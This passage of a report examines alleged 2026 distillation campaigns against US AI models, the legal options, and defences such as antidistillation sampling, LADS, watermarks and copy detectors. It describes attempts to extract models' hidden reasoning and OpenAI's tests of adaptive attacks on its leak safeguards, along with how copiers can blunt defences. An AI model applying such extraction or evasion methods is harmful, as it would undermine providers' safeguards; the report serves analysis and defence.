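The memorandum committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing good practices for defence, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) adds that the next day the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The department also sent a formal message to Beijing.

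### Kimi K3 and the July campaign

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. The White House accused Moonshot that month of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to Aviatrix, a security company. Moonshot denied this. It told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

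A new architecture doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can change a model's design and still train it on another model's answers. Outsiders would need to see K3's training data to know whether Moonshot trained it that way.

OpenAI was more cautious at first. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts that began in early July to obtain the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers.

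On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and had stopped the activity by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but didn't know whether everyone involved was working together. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

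Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that this activity helped train K3. Most of it probably did not, because K3 came out eight days before the activity peaked. The smaller number of requests in early July could have contributed only if Moonshot was still training K3 shortly before its release. The rest might have been useful for a later model.

The 16,000 July requests are few next to Anthropic's figures, but they could still be enough to matter. *s1* greatly improved a student model with only 1,000 reasoning traces. If one in ten of the July requests had succeeded, the copier would have had 1,600 traces. OpenAI described the requests as "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware found no success rate in OpenAI's account.

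By then, independent researchers had shown that a customer could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they reported to it. Their work makes the method OpenAI described credible, but doesn't show who used it.

### Models that came out too late

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader claims in a joint advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which MeriTalk dates to 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

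The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company might send millions of requests because the answers are cheap and useful, even if most of its model's ability comes from pretraining. The agencies would need evidence of how much worse the models would be without distillation to show that it is the core.

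Some of the details also conflict with public release dates. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the models on the list came out later:

| Alleged teacher of V3 and R1 | First available |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
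| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these models could have been used to train the original V3 or R1. The last three also came out after mid-2025, when the period given by the agencies ends. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later, but the advisory dates R1 to early 2025 and doesn't mention updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used.

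A different problem with the list for Moonshot is that it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone can download that model and train a student model on its answers without a fraudulent account.

These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory alone to establish which teacher model contributed to which student model. The campaigns may still have happened. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI report campaigns by some of the same companies.

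The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The fees for that data were probably small. At an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of $5.6 million. The agencies' objection makes more sense if they mean the much larger sums American companies spent developing the teacher models.

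### Larger numbers from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives exchange counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives the average per day, treating May to July as three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
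| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Confirming this would require access to Alibaba's training data.

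Not all these exchanges produced training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers its replies. The two companies saved some of those replies for training, but the customers would have needed answers anyway. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

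The counts can also be too low, because a copier can buy training data without sending any requests from its own accounts. For example, Anthropic says SenseTime bought saved conversations between Claude and other users from data vendors.

Anthropic's report doesn't support the agencies' claim that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. It says most of the customer requests Moonshot passed on in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of models. Fable 5 also came out only in June 2026, at most about six weeks before K3. Moonshot might have bought Fable's answers from a reseller without Anthropic noticing, but neither document contains evidence of this.

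Anthropic's closest evidence on the size of the gains is its own research, which found that distillation can greatly improve a student's coding, reasoning and work as an agent, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The report gives no scores or details of the experiment. Even with them, the experiment would not show how much the Chinese companies gained, because Anthropic, not those companies, ran it.

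### Distillation in the open

Much of the distillation of American models in China is public, because the people doing it have published their methods. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. These documents are better evidence than the companies' accusations in one respect, because other people can read the published papers and patents.

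In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the replies before training smaller Qwen models on them.

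A February 2026 paper by researchers at the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan covers a more specialised skill, organising several AI agents to work together on programming problems. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for this, then used the plans to train a smaller model to do the same. Reuters also found that companies were building software to automate distillation, and that specialist workers were preparing the training material.

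Chinese government documents encourage distillation too. Eight agencies published a policy in January 2026 that supports it for industrial uses, as part of a plan to spread cheaper AI through manufacturing. According to The Straits Times, the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

Developers outside China have also used answers from American companies' models, as in Alpaca and *s1*. Traces of an American model's answers in a Chinese model therefore don't prove that its developer ran a covert campaign. The published projects are much smaller than the alleged campaigns, and Reuters doesn't describe any use of fraudulent accounts in them.

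According to an unnamed US official, Chinese officials made a similar defence when they met the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, calling distillation a standard technique. They reportedly said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. By September, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

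Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Thousands of authors alleged that Anthropic had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic settled the case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. After the February disclosure, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

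Just Security answers that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. It also argues that the US government has a security interest, whatever the companies did. These distinctions are reasonable, but they don't explain why learning from a model's answers should need permission if learning from an author's book doesn't.

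### What the law covers

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. A customer who breaks these terms has breached a contract, so the provider can close the account or sue. A company that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the terms, which would make a contract claim against it harder.

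US officials say that some copying campaigns amount to theft of intellectual property, but the legal basis for this is unsettled. Trade secret law is one possible basis, though Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically collected model outputs count as trade secrets. A provider may have a better case for the reasoning it keeps hidden than for the ordinary answers it sells to the public.

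Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. According to Just Security, this law may apply more directly where a copier used false credentials. An indictment would still be hard to enforce against people in China. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, urged Congress to develop new laws criminalising intentional distillation that violates a provider's terms.

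The US government can impose sanctions without proving a crime in court. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company by adding it to the Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that crosses into theft.

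The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further by giving the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks, and by creating a public list of attackers. It would authorise sanctions but not require them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, but both houses of Congress still had to pass it.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, but the Commerce Department cited its role in modernising China's military. Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

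### How much 16 million exchanges could teach

Anthropic's February post doesn't give the length of the replies. The US agencies speak of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests an average somewhere around 1,000. With that figure, the total is

16,000,000 exchanges × 1,000 tokens = 16 billion tokens

This is about 107 times the largest imitation set that Gudibande and colleagues used, which had 150 million tokens. If the average reply had 250 tokens, the total would be 4 billion, and with 5,000 tokens it would be 80 billion. The number of examples can be compared without assuming a length:

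| Training set | Examples | All 16 million exchanges, as a multiple | DeepSeek's 150,000, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 1,000 | 16,000 | 150 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 10,750 | 1,488 | 14 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 308 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5-Chat replies used by Chi and colleagues | 200,000 | 80 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 20 | 0.19 |

The campaigns therefore collected enough exchanges to supply several ambitious fine-tuning projects. Even if only 5% of the 16 million exchanges were usable, those 800,000 would be enough to match the largest set in the table. Work by agents would yield fewer examples, because one task can take many exchanges. At 40 exchanges per task, 16 million would cover 400,000 tasks.

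Pretraining needs far more text. Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance spoke of adding a few trillion tokens of distilled data, and 16 billion tokens is less than 1% of 2 trillion. At the same average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would hold 151 billion tokens, or about 8% of 2 trillion.

These figures don't measure how much the student models improved. Blocked requests, repeated questions and poor replies can add to an exchange count without improving a model. More data can even harm a model, as it did with three of the methods Liu and colleagues tested. None of the public accusations includes the scores needed to calculate the share of the gap recovered.

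People close to the industry disagree about how much distillation has mattered. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concluded in its article on the April measures that the public record didn't yet show how important distillation was to any particular company.

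*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and that one person told Reuters better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.AI was relying on American models to some extent. It still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

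Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining, and therefore affects the smaller releases between flagship models. He expects limits on overseas computing power to have a major effect on the pretraining of the flagship models. On his account, distillation can be important to these companies without replacing the costly work of building a base model.

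## Can a provider make its model harder to copy?

A provider can make copying harder, but any answer that is useful to a customer is also a useful training example. A worked solution that lets a customer check a calculation can also be used to train a student model to do one. A defence is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the answers' value for training a student more than their value to the customer. Providers and researchers have tried showing less of the model's output, changing answers to make them worse training data, adding hidden marks that might later identify a student trained on the answers, and looking for suspicious use.

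### Showing less

Most customers read only the text of an answer, so a provider can hide token probabilities without inconveniencing them much. Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment showed that hiding probabilities protects the teacher's exact probabilities better than its abilities. Providers have therefore also begun to hide reasoning traces or replace them with summaries.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested how much a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters could learn from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The Llama model scored 3.4% on the school mathematics test GSM8K when trained only on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% when trained on the commercial models' reasoning text. Summaries helped less than full traces but still clearly improved its performance. The reasoning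 text helped much less on the harder MATH test, where the model scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11% when trained on answers alone.

Hiding the reasoning also works only if customers can't get the model to repeat it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and uses classifiers to check requests and replies for leaks. Its interface ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, if a customer alters an earlier message, the interface discards the hidden reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

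OpenAI tested these protections with six AI models that adapted their attacks to the system's responses. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on average.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to get | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This was an internal test, so outsiders can't check whether the attacks were as good as a determined copier's. The model also changed along with the safeguards. Finally, an average can hide one attack that works much better than the rest.

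Anthropic has reported a similar improvement from new safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* (2026), Anthropic's early evidence was that they cut the data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic also said that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That is also a 90% to 99% reduction, so the two claims may describe one measurement. Anonymous sources said the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models. If so, some of the copying moved there instead of stopping.

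Both companies' figures measure blocked attempts, not how much ability they kept from a student. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, but the relationship is far from proportional. Blocking 99% of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would still leave about 1.5 million, and *s1* needed only 1,000 examples. Even if a provider protected the traces perfectly, a copier could still train on the visible answers and summaries. Okdiario reported that these were sometimes the better training material in OpenAI's study.

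### Answers that teach badly

A provider can also change the answers themselves. One well-known method, antidistillation sampling (ADS), makes the teacher less likely to write the text a student would learn most from (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, *Antidistillation Sampling*, 2025).

The method needs a measure of how much a student would learn from a reply y to a question x. Let L be the student's loss on the task the provider wants to protect, and let q_θ(y | x) be the probability that a student with weights θ gives to the reply. The value of the reply for a small training step is

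v(x, y) = −∇L(θ) · ∇ log q_θ(y | x)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the student's loss fastest, and ∇ log q_θ points in the direction that training on the reply would move the weights. If they point in opposite directions, training on the reply lowers the student's loss, and v is positive. The provider then changes the teacher's probability p(y | x) to

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(−λ v(x, y))

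The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would choose between two replies with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their values to a student are 2 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually gives the less instructive reply.

This is the general form of the idea, from Allouah and colleagues. ADS approximates it one token at a time. The provider doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Calculating a gradient for every possible token would be too slow, so ADS moves the stand-in's weights slightly and compares its predictions before and after.

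One of the method's inventors reported in a talk that student accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% when the teacher's accuracy was 80%. The altered traces looked mostly reasonable but contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

Another method, DOGe, changes the teacher in advance by retraining only its last layer, so that its probabilities differ as much as possible from those of a stand-in student. Trace rewriting leaves the teacher unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite each finished answer before the customer sees it.

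The paper that introduced trace rewriting reported that it cut a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. A trace that short teaches a student very little, but it also leaves customers without an explanation.

### When the student adapts

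Tests of these defences usually assume that the copier gives every reply equal weight in training. Allouah and colleagues argue that a real copier would concentrate on the most useful replies. They model this as a game in which the provider first changes its replies by a limited amount. The copier can then reweight those replies but can't add new ones. The copier's best response mirrors the provider's. It multiplies each reply's weight by exp(ηv), where v is the reply's usefulness to the copier and η controls how selective the copier is.

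The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The GSM8K results include a second defence, product of experts, derived from the game.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student that trains equally on all replies | Student that adapts | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
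| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Adapting restored about three-quarters of the accuracy the student had lost to ADS. ADS then lowered accuracy by about five percentage points for both the student and the teacher's customers, and made answers take almost three times as long. The student's best possible score might be higher still, because the adaptation only reweighted replies already collected and used no new queries.

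Product of experts avoids gradients by using a cheaper measure of a reply's value: how much more likely the reply is under the teacher than under the stand-in student, q. With log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) in place of v, and γ in place of λ, the earlier formula becomes

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1−γ) × q(y | x)^γ

Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the stand-in gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 0.5, both words get a weight of √0.16 = 0.4, so each has a probability of one half. In the GSM8K test γ was 0.65, so the weaker stand-in had more influence than the teacher.

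The two-point difference between the defences against an adapting student is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for product of experts is stronger on speed and readability. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score whether a reader could identify and check each step of a trace, and product of experts produced more high-scoring traces than ADS. A human rater who scored 30 of the traces largely agreed with Claude's scores.

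On MATH, the student reached only 15% without a defence. ADS reduced this to 9% with equal weights, but only to 13% when the student adapted. All these results come from mathematics and fairly small models, so they might not apply to a frontier model that writes software.

Setting a defence too strong can also make the provider's own model less accurate. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the stand-in student with a smaller one but kept the same ADS setting, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. A weaker setting brought it back to 82%.

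Liu and colleagues tested how much the copier's training method matters. For the defence half of their benchmark, they used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and, again, 1,000 queries. The table shows the student's average accuracy over six tests.

| Training method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
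| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Only ADS against QEDKS, the method that uses follow-up questions, lowered the student's score by much more than a percentage point. In two of the nine cases, the student did slightly better with the defence. Trace rewriting, which had left the student almost unable to do mathematics in its inventors' test, changed the score by less than one point.

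This doesn't prove the defences are useless. Five of the six tests are multiple choice, so a student can do well on them without learning the written steps that these defences try to spoil. The student's score before training is missing here too, so it is unclear how much benefit from training the defences could have removed. But a provider can't assume that a defence will work as well against one training method as it did against another.

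### The same randomness for many accounts

Diao and colleagues tried to avoid harming customers by leaving the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Their method, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), controls the random choices the teacher makes when it writes. A number called the random seed determines those choices and normally varies from one request to the next.

LADS groups questions by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked from each group. The group and the count together determine the seed. For example, someone who asks three questions about percentages gets three different seeds, so their answers vary as usual. If a copier has 50 accounts and each asks its first question about percentages, all 50 get the same seed and may receive very similar answers.

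The simplest case is a model that generates samples without taking questions. Fifty accounts that each request 20 samples would normally collect 1,000 different ones, but with LADS, all fifty get the same 20. Diao and colleagues prove that the usual bound on the gap between the student's training error and its error on new cases then scales with 1/√20 instead of 1/√1,000, which makes it about seven times larger.

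"Lossless" has a precise meaning here. For any single account, each answer has the same probabilities as without the defence, and repeated answers remain independent. The defence is aimed at a copier who spreads similar questions over many accounts, and it leaves a copier with one account unaffected. In the language experiments, students trained under LADS still kept more than half of their gains:

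| Test | Student | Gain without LADS | Gain with LADS | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1, 8B | 29.8 points | 19.1 points | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 49.5 points | 36.4 points | 0.74 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.6 points | 8.9 points | 0.61 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 26.5 points | 21.4 points | 0.81 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5, 7B | 15.3 points | 8.5 points | 0.56 |

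The defence makes answers to similar questions more alike, so it was well suited to a copier that asked each question in ten wordings. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copier asking about many subjects would trigger more groups and lose less.

The strength of the link between accounts also matters. An image experiment with 50 accounts measured how far the student's pictures were from real photographs. The score was 8.5 without LADS and 29.8 with LADS at full strength, but only 9.2 when the shared randomness and the accuracy of the grouping were both set to 0.7.

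### Marks that a student might inherit

A provider that can't prevent copying might still want to prove that it happened. One way is to put a statistical mark, or watermark, in the teacher's answers and look for it in the student's. In a common version, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary to favour at each point, and the teacher chooses favoured tokens slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

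An unmarked model would use favoured tokens about 250 times in 1,000, typically give or take about 14. If a suspect model used 300, the probability of that happening by chance (the p-value) would be well below one in a thousand. A p-value that small counts as evidence of copying.

Liu and colleagues tested three marking methods. The next table gives p-values for one of them, Radioactivity.

| Training method | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
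|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The marks made hardly any difference to plain imitation or QEDKS, and with SODA the evidence became weaker. More worryingly, the QEDKS student trained on unmarked answers had a p-value of about one in 40 million. A provider relying on the p-value alone would have been almost certain that this student had learned from marked text.

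Of the other two methods, ADFP found no signal with plain imitation or SODA, and GINSEW's signal was practically zero in every student. None of the marks changed accuracy by as much as one percentage point, so they did little harm, at least to the student. A thousand answers may be too few to pass on a mark. Diao and colleagues note that the inventors of Radioactivity found marks in students even when only a small fraction of the training text carried them.

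A provider can also compare a suspect model with the teacher without marking anything. DuFFin, the method Liu and colleagues tested, measures how often the two models choose the same option on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three copies agreed with the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. Four models that had not learned from the teacher's answers agreed with it on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%.

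Any threshold low enough to catch all three copies would therefore also have flagged the four other models. Three of those four came from the teacher's own Qwen family, which might explain some of the agreement. But the fourth, with 36%, was a Mistral model from a different company, and it still resembled the teacher more than two of the copies did.

### Recognising a copier

Providers can try to stop copying earlier by looking for unusual requests. The three detectors in Liu and colleagues' benchmark examine 50 requests at a time. They convert each request into numbers that represent its meaning, then compare the batch with ordinary traffic or look for suspicious similarities among its requests.

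| Detector | Plain-imitation batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Ordinary batches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

Two of the detectors easily recognised QEDKS's templates and follow-ups. The plain imitation queries were mostly real chatbot requests, so their wording gave little sign of copying. Four ordinary batches are also far too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

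A real provider has more information about its customers than these detectors use. The Tribune reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI tightened its controls on new accounts and its monitoring of networks of related users. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for unauthorised distillation. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. Neither company's reported figures include the number of honest customers caught by mistake.

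### The cost to honest users

If copiers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 copiers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. A provider would need other evidence before closing an account.

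A provider also can't tell from the requests whether the customer has permission. CNAS notes that some companies, including OpenAI, offer tools that let business customers distill their own versions of a model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the open Olmo models, describes distillation as standard industry practice and the use of closed models for it as a long-standing grey area. Olmo learned from both open and closed models. A strict detector could flag this kind of research as well as secret copying.

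Defences that alter a model's answers can also affect legitimate users. ADS and product of experts gave customers more wrong answers and made them wait longer. LADS does not affect a person with one account, but a research group that evaluates a model through many accounts would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues recommend that providers give such groups separate access without the defence.

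A less obvious drawback of hiding a model's reasoning is that customers and auditors have less to inspect when an answer looks wrong. A correct answer may come from a sound argument or a lucky mistake, and a short summary of the reasoning may not show which. A provider could let selected auditors see the full reasoning, but it would then be choosing who checks its model.

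## How does copying change the speed at which capabilities spread?

Leading AI developers usually have a new capability to themselves for only a few months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was about three months. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

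The estimates measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. That gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

Even the backward-looking gap is imprecise, because developers release models months apart. Suppose a leader's models score 150 in August and 155 in December, and a follower releases a model that scores 153 in February. The lag is between two and six months. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 153 2.4 months after August, which makes the lag 3.6 months.

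Other organisations have used different tests. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, used METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on cyber tasks, according to NDTV. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

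| Estimate by | Models compared | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight and closed, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
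| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science, abstract reasoning | 8 months |

Epoch AI's two averages differ partly because the longer one goes back to 2023, when Chinese developers were much further behind. The estimates also differ on the trend. The AI Security Institute put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed. CAISI says the gap is widening, while The Decoder notes that an independent index shows it holding fairly steady.

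Mozilla's figures imply that open models are catching up even faster, with the length of task they can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. That seems unlikely if open models depend partly on learning from closed ones.

More recent reports suggest that the followers are falling further behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

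Differences in test scores are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Chinese models were within 6% of American ones on leading benchmarks in June 2026, compared with 9% in May. These scores don't show whether a follower would need a month or a year to close the remaining gap.

### Which parts of the lag copying shortens

Suppose a follower sets out to match a new model on the day its developer finishes it, and the developer then tests the model for two months before selling access. The follower could work out the methods and make the training data itself, or collect answers from the new model once it is on sale. The durations here are invented:

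| Stage | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for access | 0 months | 2 months |
| Finding methods and making training data | 9 months | 2 months |
| Training | 3 months | 3 months |
| Testing and release | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 13 months | 8 months |

Copying saves seven months on methods and data but adds a two-month wait. Measured from the leader's public release, as in Epoch AI's figures, the lag falls from 11 months to 6.

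The second stage probably takes up much of a leader's effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments, research and making synthetic data. A follower who already knows what works could skip some of this, though apparently not most of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

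Training can take far less than three months if the follower already has a suitable base model. A developer could fine-tune a finished base model in five weeks. According to the blogger ignacyr, Moonshot defended Kimi K3 by saying that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a state-of-the-art model. That is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out fine-tuning an existing base model on them.

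Followers can also save time without collecting anyone's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses "drafting" for all the ways a follower benefits from a leader, including distillation. For example, a company that waits a few months can often buy the same data sets and practice environments for much less than the leader paid.

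### How much of the catching up comes from copying

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese AI developers catch up with American ones. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

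If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, these figures give a simple rule for the lead produced by a ratio r of computing power:

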